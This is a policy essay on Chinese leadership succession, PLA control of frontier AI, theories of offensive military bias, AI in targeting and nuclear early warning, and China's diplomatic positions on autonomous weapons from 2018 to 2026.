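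On the first day, the six remaining members of the Standing Committee meet. The general secretary normally calls these meetings, and the Party constitution has no rule for who calls them after his death. The vice president becomes president under the state constitution, but the president does not command the army. Only the Central Committee can elect a new general secretary and choose a new CMC chairman. The six therefore ask Zhang Shengmin to tell the theatre commanders to keep their troops in barracks.

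A commander who receives that call has reason to hesitate, because the chairman is supposed to sign every document the CMC issues and there is no chairman. In 1989, according to Torigian, some officers believed an order needed the signatures of Deng, Zhao and Yang Shangkun. Most commanders would probably obey anyway, because an order to do nothing is easy to follow and it would be hard to punish them for following it.

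On the second day, the Standing Committee splits three to three between two candidates. The Politburo could split evenly too. It began with 24 members in 2022, four have fallen from power and Zhang Shengmin has joined, so it would have 20 without Xi. If the other 19 split ten to nine, Zhang Shengmin, a general, could create or prevent a tie with his own vote, without using any troops.

The third day is the most dangerous, because about 200 Central Committee members are on their way to Beijing and one side can see that it will lose. That side has a reason to arrest its rivals before the vote, as Hua did. It would need the guards more than the army. Police data could help it find its rivals, and a friendly administrator could suspend a hostile commander's access to the network. But the rivals might have the same tools, and if each side could watch the other prepare, both would be tempted to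 act sooner.

By the fourth or fifth day, the Central Committee would probably have elected someone. A quick compromise is most likely, because all the civilians would have a lot to lose from a fight that brought in troops. The new leader would chair the Party's CMC at once, but until the legislature also filled the equivalent state post, a defeated rival could claim that the army had no lawful commander.

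Generals who had helped the winner would expect something in return. They would probably want an end to the investigations first, since their own freedom would depend on it, and then promotions and money. Control of a frontier model would be a less obvious demand, because most of them lack technical backgrounds. But a new leader who wanted to please them might offer it, or might stop asking what the army was doing with the models it already had.

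## Do military organisations push AI towards offensive use?

A new leader who gave the generals a frontier model would have to trust their judgment about how to use it. Some political scientists think soldiers are biased towards attack, even when defence would make their country safer, because attacking serves the army's interests as an organisation. If they are right, an army that controlled advanced AI would develop it mainly for striking first. This theory fits some of the PLA's habits, but Xi's control over the army has undermined part of the theory. The civilians who might control AI instead are also not necessarily more peaceful.

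### Why armies might prefer to attack

Barry Posen set out much of the theory in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a study of France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. Posen assumes that officers dislike uncertainty and deal with the chaos of war by rehearsing standard plans. The attacker chooses the time and place, so it can carry out its plan and disrupt the enemy's, while a defender has to improvise. Officers also want larger budgets, and an army that advances across a border usually needs more troops, vehicles and fuel than one that holds a line. Finally, they want to run their own affairs, and offensive operations are complicated enough to discourage civilians from interfering.

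Posen found that civilians looked more closely at military plans when they felt their country was threatened, and sometimes overruled officers. In the late 1930s, for example, British ministers made the Royal Air Force spend more on fighters for defence, although its leaders preferred bombers.

Similar ideas may help to explain the First World War. According to Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, the European powers planned to attack even though trenches and accurate fire gave defenders a huge advantage by 1914, as the Boer and Russo-Japanese wars had shown. In *Ideology of the Offensive*, Snyder argues that military planners' biases led them to favour attack even when their motive was self-defence. French officers, for instance, had a professional reason to believe in attack. Republican politicians wanted to rely more on reservists,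 whom the officers considered fit only for defence, so a plan to attack justified keeping a large professional army.

Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that when leaders think attacking is easy, they see more to gain from moving first, react faster and more strongly to each other's moves, and keep more secrets because a leak could do them more harm. The belief has these effects even when it is false, as it was in 1914. If Chinese and American leaders both came to fear, as the PLA academics Rong and Hu do, that AGI would favour whoever struck first, a crisis between them would become more dangerous even if AGI actually favoured the defender.

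Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes how military routines can create danger even if nobody wants to attack, because soldiers often keep following them after circumstances have changed. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Air Force test-fired an intercontinental missile from California because the test was already on the schedule. The same week, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and the alarm spread to other airfields. At one in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired incorrectly and sent pilots running to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive towards the aircraft to stop them. If software had launched armed drones when the alarm sounded, the officer would have arrived too late.

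### Are soldiers really keener on war?

Richard Betts examined the advice that American officers gave their presidents in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977). He found that officers were generally no keener than civilian advisers to start using force, but once the president had decided to fight, they tended to want more force than the civilians did, and sooner. Generals with a frontier model might therefore be as reluctant as civilians to begin a war, but less willing to limit what the model did once the war had begun.

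Elizabeth Kier argues in *Imagining War* (1997) that an army's preferences depend on its culture. In 1928 French politicians cut military service to one year, partly because the left distrusted professional soldiers. French officers believed that one-year conscripts could not carry out an offensive, so they planned to defend. Officers in another army might have drawn a different conclusion from the same law. The French army had been committed to attacking in 1914, and it presumably still wanted money and independence in the 1930s, so those interests alone cannot explain why its doctrine changed.

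*Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks, 2012) compared how often different kinds of dictatorship start conflicts. It classified regimes by whether other members of the elite could hold the leader to account and whether civilians or officers ruled. For pairs of countries in each year from 1946 to 1999, it recorded whether one had started a militarised dispute with the other, which could be anything from a threat to an invasion.

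| Regime | Can the elite restrain the leader? | Who rules? | Likelihood of starting disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Yes | Civilians | About the same as a democracy |
| Junta | Yes | Officers | Higher |
| Boss | No | A civilian | Higher |
| Strongman | No | An officer | Higher |

Weeks's explanation is that civilian elites are more sceptical of force than officers, and can punish a leader who starts a foolish war. Nobody can reliably punish a boss or a strongman for this. The men who reach such positions also tend to have personal qualities that make them more willing to use force.

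China under Hu Jintao fits the machine type, but under Xi it looks more like a boss regime, since he has abolished his term limit and removed most of his high command without visible resistance. On these findings, giving the army more power would be riskier than leaving AI with a collective civilian leadership, but not obviously riskier than leaving it with Xi.

These statistics are only a rough guide to China. Hostile neighbours could cause both military rule and frequent disputes, which would make officers look more aggressive than they are. Most militarised disputes also fall far short of war, and no country in the study had a large lead in AI.

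### What Chinese officers planned when they could choose

PLA officers have sometimes had considerable freedom to write China's military strategy, so the strategies they wrote are evidence of whether they preferred attack. *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity* (Fravel, 2018) counts nine national strategies since 1949 and treats those of 1956, 1980 and 1993 as major changes. Senior officers led the work on all three.

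The 1956 and 1980 strategies do not fit the idea that officers naturally prefer to attack. The 1956 strategy was a plan to resist an American landing in the north-east, with about a quarter of the ground forces holding permanent fortifications while the rest moved to meet the attack. The 1980 strategy relied on fixed defences against a Soviet invasion. The 1993 strategy focused on Taiwan and called for forces that could move quickly, so it was better suited to offensive operations. But unification with Taiwan was already the Party's goal, and the officers who discussed the strategy reaffirmed the principle of striking only after the enemy has struck.

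This is good evidence that not all militaries prefer to attack. But China was then much weaker than the United States and the Soviet Union, and its officers could hardly have planned to invade either. A stronger PLA might behave more as Posen expects.

Fravel finds that major changes in Chinese military strategy needed both a new way of fighting, revealed by other countries' wars, and a united Party leadership that was willing to delegate. PLA leaders began studying the Gulf War within days of its end in 1991, but they could not adopt a new strategy while the Party was divided over economic reform and busy investigating officers' loyalty after Tiananmen. They adopted one in January 1993, a few months after Deng won the argument over reform.

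The spread of drones and AI in recent wars could be another such change in warfare. But Xi seems much less willing to delegate than Deng was, so the resulting strategy may reflect his preferences more than his officers'. Mao set a precedent in 1964 when he imposed a strategy of "luring the enemy in deep". According to Fravel, he did this to justify a reversal in economic policy and attack his political opponents.

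*China and Strategic Culture* (Scobell, 2002) identifies another source of aggression, which it calls a "Cult of Defense". Most Chinese leaders sincerely believe both that their country has a uniquely peaceful tradition and that any war it fights is just. They can therefore describe almost any use of force as defensive, even a pre-emptive attack. One Chinese military scholar told Scobell that all eight of the country's military actions since 1949 had been in self-defence, which would include its invasion of Vietnam in 1979. *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment* (Stevens, 2026) similarly calls Chinese strategic culture defensive in strategy and offensive in tactics.

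Scobell finds these beliefs among civilian leaders as well as officers, so keeping AI away from the army would not remove them. The beliefs are less useful for predicting when China will fight, because Scobell says the culture has been constant, yet China has fought no major war since 1979.

### Which premises hold under Xi?

Posen's premise about uncertainty fits the PLA well. The high command has lost its last combat-tested leaders, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *After the Purge*. Officers who have never fought may find it especially hard to improvise, so a rehearsed opening strike should appeal to them more than a long defence in which the enemy chooses the next move. But officers who don't know how their own troops would perform also have a good reason to avoid war.

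The premise about budgets also holds, though it explains preparations for war better than war itself. A plan to take Taiwan justifies more ships, aircraft and missiles than a plan to defend the coast. The services can get this money in peacetime, while a war would put their equipment and their leaders' careers at risk.

The premise about autonomy doesn't fit the PLA well at present. Xi claims the final decision on all major military questions, so a general who used a complicated war plan to keep him out of those decisions would risk an investigation. AI could give officers back some autonomy, because Xi can't check a targeting model himself and has to trust whoever tested it.

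Close Party control doesn't solve the problem with routines that Sagan describes, and may make it worse. Organisations become safer when people report mistakes, but an officer who fears inspectors has good reason to hide that a program chose the wrong target during an exercise.

Political control can also affect how well an army fights, depending on what the ruler fears. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2016) argues that rulers who fear coups tend to promote loyal officers over able ones, restrict training, centralise command and stop units from sharing information. Rulers with less reason to fear a coup can do the opposite, and are likely to if they face a strong enemy or want to take territory. The paper compares North and South Vietnam from 1954 to 1975. Politicians interfered heavily in both armies, but the North's practices came close to those of Israel and the United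 States.

The PLA has some features of each type. It prepares seriously for war, and the growth of the People's Armed Police has freed it from most internal security work, as Tirk (2026) argues in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*. But Xi has centralised command and made loyalty the first requirement for promotion.

The kind of AI the army gets may depend on why Xi is purging its officers. In *Is China's military as strong as it looks?*, Culver, Czin and Hass (2026) think he mainly wants absolute political control. In *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, Wuthnow examines the purged officers' careers and finds more support for the view that Xi wants to clean up the army so that it can fight. If Xi mainly wants control, he should prefer AI that monitors officers and waits for permission from the centre, but he has more reason to let commanders use AI freely if he wants an army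 that can fight.

### Choosing targets quickly

A military's preferences could affect its AI through the targets that officers train it to find and the speed they demand. PLA units and theorists want models that track ships and satellites and find weak points in an enemy's network. Such a model would probably recommend attacking satellites, radars and command posts in the first hours of a war, before the enemy could move or protect them.

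Software that can blind the other side's sensors raises the risk of war because each side relies on its sensors to tell whether it is under attack. If Chinese commanders thought American software could blind them within an hour, they would be tempted to strike first, and American commanders would have the same reason to worry about Chinese software.

Better AI could also reduce the pressure to attack. Posen argues that officers like offence partly because defenders don't know what will happen next. A commander who could reliably follow an enemy fleet for two days as it approached would have less need to sink it in port. The commander would have to trust the sensors to survive, so this effect would be strongest early in a crisis and would disappear if either side began attacking the other's sensors.

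### Delegating to machines and junior officers

The more effective armies in Talmadge's account let field commanders make many decisions, because headquarters is too slow. AI makes it harder to choose how much to delegate. A group of drones that loses its radio link has to come home, wait or act by itself. PLA writers who insist on human command also accept that machines may need some autonomy.

Delegation raises the risk that fighting will continue after leaders want it to stop. Suppose a commander gives 50 drones permission to attack radars for six hours, and the two governments agree on a ceasefire after two. If jamming blocks the new order, the drones could keep attacking for another four hours. The enemy might reasonably conclude that China had broken the agreement. Junior officers can cause the same problem if they act on old orders, though they may notice that the other side has stopped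 shooting.

Xi's distrust of his officers lowers this risk. He is unlikely to let a brigade commander or a program start a war, and he could require permission from Beijing before any weapon fired across the Taiwan Strait. These restrictions would also make the PLA less effective against an enemy that cut its communications. If Xi knows about this weakness, it gives him another reason not to attack.

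### Telling the leader what he wants to hear

An army's AI depends on the accuracy of the reports it is given. Suppose a war plan needs 70 working missiles, and a brigade with 100 missiles reports that 90 work when only 60 do. A planning model using that report would show a surplus of 20 missiles when the brigade was actually 10 short. A more powerful model would make the same mistake if it had no other source of information.

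The model could also make the false figure more persuasive. Xi knows that officers exaggerate, but he might trust a computer forecast presented as the result of 10,000 simulations of the war. He could then order an attack that he would have rejected if a general had recommended it.

But AI can also expose false reports if it has independent data. Fuel consumption, orders for spare parts and recordings from test launches would all help show how many missiles work. Xi could use a program that compared them with the brigade's report to find problems that no officer dared to tell him about. Whether this happens depends on who controls the program, since the people who buy and test weapons also have the most to hide.

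### False alarms and nuclear weapons

Errors in data or software matter most in nuclear warning. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and has traditionally planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Its arsenal has passed 600 warheads and may exceed 1,000 within the decade, according to Erickson (2025), a digest of an official report on China's military. The PLA is developing an "early warning counterstrike", which means launching missiles after it detects an attack but before the enemy's warheads land.

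Some American officials conclude that China has abandoned its no first use policy. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) describes this as a possible explanation for the nuclear build-up, but not necessarily the most likely one. An early warning counterstrike is compatible with no first use if the warning is correct, but if the warning is wrong, China would start a nuclear war while believing it was retaliating.

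The Jamestown Foundation points out that a country that plans to launch on warning has only minutes to decide, which gives it a strong reason to use AI to interpret the data. In an earlier study, Kania identified decision support, targeting and secure communications as possible uses of new technology in the PLA's nuclear command.

Warning software can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening, and making one error less likely usually makes the other more likely. Suppose satellites detect 1,000 harmless flashes a year from fires, rocket tests and sunlight on clouds. If the software mistakes one in 1,000 for a missile, it will raise about one false alarm a year, but if engineers make it more sensitive and it mistakes one in 100, it will raise about ten.

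Chinese specialists seem to worry more about missing an attack. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that Chinese specialists concentrated on avoiding missed detections, unlike American military analysts. It also reports that a director at a Rocket Force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. One commendation is weak evidence about the whole force, but it is the kind of incentive that concerns Sagan, because the army rewarded an official for speed and the accidents that the old measures would have prevented are hard to count.

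The PLA knows about the danger. In 2021 an expert writing in the *PLA Daily* used false alarms from 1980 and 1983 as a warning. In 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he reasoned that a real attack would involve more missiles. A program could have made the same inference, but only if its designers had thought of it.

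AI could also reduce false alarms by quickly comparing satellite data with radar. A Chinese-language bibliography by the European Leadership Network (2023) records the argument that faster and more accurate analysis would help strategic stability. It also records concerns about AI in command systems and autonomous nuclear weapons.

According to Fravel, nuclear strategy is the one area of defence policy that the Party has never delegated to top officers. It has relied on its own leaders, civilian scientists and weapons designers. Generals are therefore unlikely to be able to talk China into a nuclear first strike. Party control offers less protection against a false alarm, because soldiers run the warning system and decide what reaches the leader. Xi agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a person with five minutes to decide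 may have little choice but to rely on the software.

### Do the purges make war more likely?

The purges change the advice Xi receives and how free he is to ignore it. Wuthnow (2026) argues in *The Danger in the Middle* that the purges reduce the risk of a major war for a year or two, raise it in the late 2020s and early 2030s, and may lower it again after Xi leaves power.

In the near term, the PLA lacks experienced leaders. Of 43 generals and admirals purged since July 2023, 29 were senior operational commanders. Finding replacements is slow because many candidates had links to the disgraced generals and because the purges also hit the bodies that vet candidates. Wuthnow thinks that the PLA could still rehearse attacks or perhaps impose a limited quarantine on Taiwan, but that the purges have probably delayed its readiness for a full-scale war.

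The danger grows once new commanders have settled in. They will probably be more capable than their predecessors, as Saunders also expects, and this could make Xi more confident. They will also have less power to object. Xi will be older and may care more about his legacy, and he may doubt that his successor could control the army well enough to take Taiwan. Wuthnow compares this with the optimism that led Vladimir Putin into Ukraine.

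The contrary view is that the purges make Xi wary of attacking Taiwan. He has learned that officers he chose were corrupt, so he has little reason to believe their replacements when they say they are ready. The new officers may also be less competent. Small Wars Journal's *Why Xi's Search for Loyalty is Strangling the PLA's Effectiveness* (2026) argues that Xi's emphasis on loyalty will probably make the PLA less effective, because commanders need professional autonomy on a modern battlefield. A chapter in CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* also predicts several years of reduced readiness, but a more politically reliable force.

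However, weakening an army does not always make it safer. ISDP (2026) argues that the loss of experienced leaders could cause miscalculation, and that newly promoted officers may try to prove their loyalty by being assertive. This danger is greater in a confrontation between ships or aircraft than in the decision to invade Taiwan, because Xi would make that decision himself.

Wuthnow and those who expect Xi to be wary mostly agree about the next year or two, but they differ over whether Xi will come to trust his new commanders. Xi's caution so far supports those who expect him to be wary. Wuthnow himself notes that Xi has used the armed forces aggressively in regional disputes but tried to avoid lethal force. AI could weaken that caution, because if Xi trusted a planning model more than his generals, he might regain the confidence to attack before the armed forces had become any better at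 fighting.

### The alternative to the generals

If the army did not control China's most advanced AI, Xi would still have the final say over it. A company would probably hold the weights, with the MSS or the police guarding them. This would be civilian control, but Chinese history gives little reason to expect civilian leaders to show restraint. Mao sent troops into Korea in 1950 despite the doubts of many colleagues, including the general Lin Biao. Deng decided to invade Vietnam in 1979 and to send the army into Beijing in 1989.

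Security ministries have their own biases. Like military officers, their officers want money and independence, and their work teaches them to look for hidden enemies. The ministries would have less reason than the PLA to build AI for sinking ships, and more reason to use it for espionage, sabotage, foreign influence and surveillance at home. Some of these uses carry less risk of immediate war, but they are easier to hide, and a cyber operation against a power grid could still provoke a military response.

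The ministries might not give Xi better information either. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Russia's FSB, a security service, had encouraged the Kremlin to expect a quick collapse of the Ukrainian government. An MSS officer who depended on Xi for promotion would have much the same reason as a general to confirm what Xi already believed.

Dividing control could still help. If the army needed the MSS's permission to run a frontier model, someone outside the chain of command would see the request, and the delay might give leaders time to reconsider. In a nuclear alert, however, the army would not tolerate that delay and would demand its own copy of the model.

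Whether anyone can refuse Xi matters more for decisions about war than whether soldiers or civilians run the model. The civilian regimes in Weeks's study were less warlike when a leader's colleagues could hold him to account for a bad decision. Moving a model from a military institute to a civilian ministry would not give Xi's colleagues that power.

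## Does the army's practice match China's diplomacy on military AI?

Even if nobody in China can refuse Xi, other governments might hope to restrain the PLA's use of AI through international agreements. Since 2018 Chinese diplomats have called for a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons and for human control of military AI, and Xi has agreed with Joe Biden that people should make decisions about nuclear weapons. The PLA is known to have acted against few of these positions, mainly because China worded them loosely enough to allow every weapon the army is known to want.

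### From the 2018 ban to the 2025 white paper

China made its best-known offer in April 2018, at talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts landmines, blinding lasers and some other weapons. The Chinese delegation said it wanted a short protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The protocol would have left countries free to develop and produce them.

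A Chinese working paper for the same talks listed five basic characteristics of such weapons:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no person intervenes or controls it at any point during its task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and injures regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
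- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

According to the paper, the definition should include these five characteristics but not be limited to them. The ban would therefore cover only weapons with all five, and negotiators could narrow it further by adding a sixth.

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI in general. In it, China asks all countries, and major powers especially, to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also asks them to keep weapons under human control, make the technology safer and more reliable, and never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. The paper is the closest China has come to renouncing a bid for dominance, but it proposes no inspections or deadlines and does not define "absolute".

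In 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. Unacceptable weapons have the same five characteristics as before. Acceptable weapons can be highly autonomous, but they must stay under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and their use must comply with the laws of war.

The State Council's white paper on arms control, published in November 2025, largely repeats the principles China set out in 2021. Chinese diplomats also say they support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons once conditions are ripe, which lets China decide when that is.

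### Which weapons would the definition ban?

The 2018 definition is easiest to judge by applying it to real types of weapon.

| Characteristic | Loitering munition without a radio link | Drone swarm with a recall command | Automated air defence gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the task | Yes, after launch | Yes, if it picks its own targets | Yes, in automatic mode |
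| Impossible to stop | Yes | No | No |
| Attacks regardless of target | No | No | No |
| Learns beyond what people expected | No | Possibly | No |
| **Banned?** | **No** | **No** | **No** |

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that China bought in the 1990s, targets radars. A version without a radio link comes closest to falling under the ban because nobody can call it back. But it attacks only radars whose signals match those in its memory, and it doesn't learn.

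The swarm falls outside the definition because it has a recall command, even if the drones choose their own targets. The definition does not require the command to work when an enemy jams the radio, which is when it would matter most. The gun, a type many warships carry, fires at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react, but the crew can switch it off.

A weapon that met all five conditions would be useless to almost any army, since it might kill the army's own soldiers and nobody could stop it. The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate weapons, so the proposed ban would have changed very little.

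China's 2022 categories also leave a gap between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. The loitering munition isn't unacceptable, because it chooses its targets selectively, but it isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. China's proposal doesn't prohibit everything outside the acceptable category. If it did, the PLA would have to give up such munitions, and perhaps any swarm that keeps attacking after it loses contact.

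### Summits and votes

China has been more willing to support general appeals than detailed ones. The summits in this table belong to a series on responsible military AI that the Netherlands began in 2023.

| Date | Text | China's choice |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, summit in The Hague | Endorsed it |
| December 2023 | UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained |
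| September 2024 | Blueprint for action, summit in Seoul | Did not endorse it |
| December 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on military AI | Voted for it |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained |
| February 2026 | Declaration, summit in A Coruña, Spain | Did not endorse it |

China may have refused simply because American allies organised the summits and it prefers to discuss such rules at the UN, but it also abstained on a UN resolution in 2025. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2025), the resolution asked CCW members to work towards completing the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation". China could have supported that without giving up any weapons. However, the United States voted against the same resolution and also declined to endorse the declaration in A Coruña.

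### The talks of 2026

The CCW's expert group spent three years on a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. Its chair told delegates that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September (United Nations, 2026). The report contained elements of an agreement but left open whether it would be binding. Le Poidevin (2026) reported opposition from the United States and Russia the same day, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. In October, 163 countries supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

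The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide whether to start negotiating. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a treaty within a year, and a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate one by 2028. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties could block negotiations.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the proposal was weakened on the last night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Under the text at about two in the morning, countries would still "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, countries would only "elaborate" an instrument, and the prohibitions were gone. They have until 2028 to do so,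 according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

China was not one of the main obstacles to a new protocol. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists it among the countries that expressed "support or willingness" for one. That phrase is second-hand and could mean anything from active support to not objecting. China also risked little by being agreeable while Russia was blocking the talks. Its real position would have become clear only when negotiators had to define the banned weapons.

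Other military powers were no more willing to accept binding rules. The same account lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Japan and the United States were among those that blocked progress towards binding rules at the previous review conference, in 2021, according to The Japan Times (2021).

### Who decides to use nuclear weapons?

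At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by then.

The statement would rule out a fully automatic system that launched missiles if it judged that the leadership was dead. Xi, who commands the PLA, made the statement in person, so it carries more weight than a paper by diplomats. But it is a sentence in a summit statement, not a treaty, and it includes no means of checking compliance.

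The 2024 wording also covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, so Xi would comply with it even if he just followed the warning software. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader commitment to keep people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That would plausibly cover the warning system as well. The narrower wording suits China because it is developing an early warning counterstrike.

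### A dialogue without the army?

China and the United States held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. In May 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing, China announced a new dialogue. The United States issued no matching statement at the time. In July the Chinese foreign ministry said it was ready to carry out what the leaders had agreed on AI (Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026)).

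Xi and Trump discussed AI in depth during Xi's state visit to the United States in September, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). A few days later, Beijing said it was willing to continue exchanges with the United States through their intergovernmental dialogue (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

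The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, because it covers conventional war too. But *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as adding that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". That might allow AI to act alone in minor ones, such as a drone attack on a patrol boat.

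*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. A meeting with Vladimir Putin during the same trip produced general language on nuclear risks but no specific steps (EconoTimes, *Trump's Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal*, 2026).

It is unclear who would speak for China in the new dialogue. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the 2024 delegation, which included nobody from the army. The Asia Society thinks the ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical knowledge to direct the PLA. It suggests that Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, could become a key figure. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees trade negotiations with the United States, would be a natural counterpart for Bessent.

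The army could influence China's position without sending anyone to diplomatic talks. The CMC's Science and Technology Commission has "rapid response groups" in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an that look for useful commercial technology. They give the PLA its own way to assess frontier AI and report to the leadership.

The PLA will probably stay out of the first rounds of talks. The Asia Society expects them to begin with risks that both governments already recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that at an AI conference in Shanghai in July, proposals to stop criminals or terrorists from misusing AI seemed more promising than proposals about losing control of it. China has also suspended military talks to punish Washington before, for example after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

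Without the PLA, the dialogue could do little about military AI. One model raised in Shanghai was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules for American and Soviet ships and aircraft that met at sea. Naval officers negotiated much of it and reviewed it every year. A similar rule on how close an armed drone may fly to a warship would need officers on both sides who knew what their drones could do and could order crews to comply.

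### Commitments and practice

This table compares China's main positions with what is publicly known about the army. "Consistent" means only that there is no known conflict.

| Position | What is known of the PLA's practice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the use of weapons with all five characteristics (2018) | It has no known weapon of this kind | Consistent |
| Keep weapons under human control (2021) | Its writers defend human command, but some would let drones attack under rules set in advance | Untestable |
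| Do not seek absolute military advantage (2021) | It wants AI to offset American strengths | Untestable |
| Make military AI safer and more reliable (2021) | It allows suppliers little time, and Chinese authors complain of poor testing | Inconsistent, on limited evidence |
| Oppose the use of AI to spread disinformation (2023) | One unit asked for tools to make fake videos | Inconsistent |
| Keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons (2024) | It is developing an early warning counterstrike, with no sign of automatic launch | Untestable |
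| Involve humans in military decisions that use AI (2026) | It has published no rules for this | Untestable |

The clearest conflict is over disinformation. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' affairs. The PLA unit that asked for a library of fake media also wanted to make new fakes, which is hard to reconcile with the initiative. The unit may never have received the library, and it could have used some of the fakes to train programs that detect deepfakes.

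Other governments cannot test whether the army follows China's positions on human control, because a strike that a person approved looks the same from outside as one that software chose. They would need to see the weapon's records or its rules of engagement, and no army readily shows those to a rival.

### Deception, division or careful drafting?

China's refusal to sign the non-binding texts in Seoul and A Coruña suggests that it prefers not to make detailed promises that its army might break. A government that planned to cheat would have had little reason to refuse, because it could have signed the texts, taken the credit and ignored them. The request for fake media, however, fits a simpler explanation, that China makes insincere promises of peace to slow its rivals while the PLA builds whatever it likes.

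Another possibility is that the foreign ministry does not speak for the PLA and may not know what the PLA is doing. After the PLA destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite with a missile in January 2007, the ministry took 12 days to confirm it. Poor coordination could easily explain the fake media, since diplomats are unlikely to read a small unit's purchase requests. It explains the weapons positions less well. Diplomats who didn't know the army's plans would probably have proposed banning something it wanted at least once, and there is no known case of that. The 2024 statement also came from Xi himself.

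The best explanation is that China drafts its positions to avoid ruling out any weapon the PLA plans to have. It did something similar with space weapons. In 2008 China and Russia proposed a treaty against placing weapons in orbit, which would still have let both countries build and test ground-launched missiles like the one China had used the year before. The evidence for deliberate drafting is circumstantial, consisting mostly of how well the positions suit the army. In 2018 governments also had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and several thought of such weapons as futuristic.

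Britain is the closest parallel. Its military doctrine defined an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher-level intent", which no existing weapon could do, so British governments could say that they had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and lets officials decide what is appropriate.

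The Pentagon has published its rules on autonomous weapons, which require senior officials to review many kinds before development and again before use. Members of Congress can ask whether those reviews took place. China has published no comparable procedure for the PLA. Other governments would learn more about China's intentions if it published one than if it made another statement on human control. They would also learn more if China agreed to ban a weapon that the PLA already has, such as a loitering munition that nobody can call back after launch.
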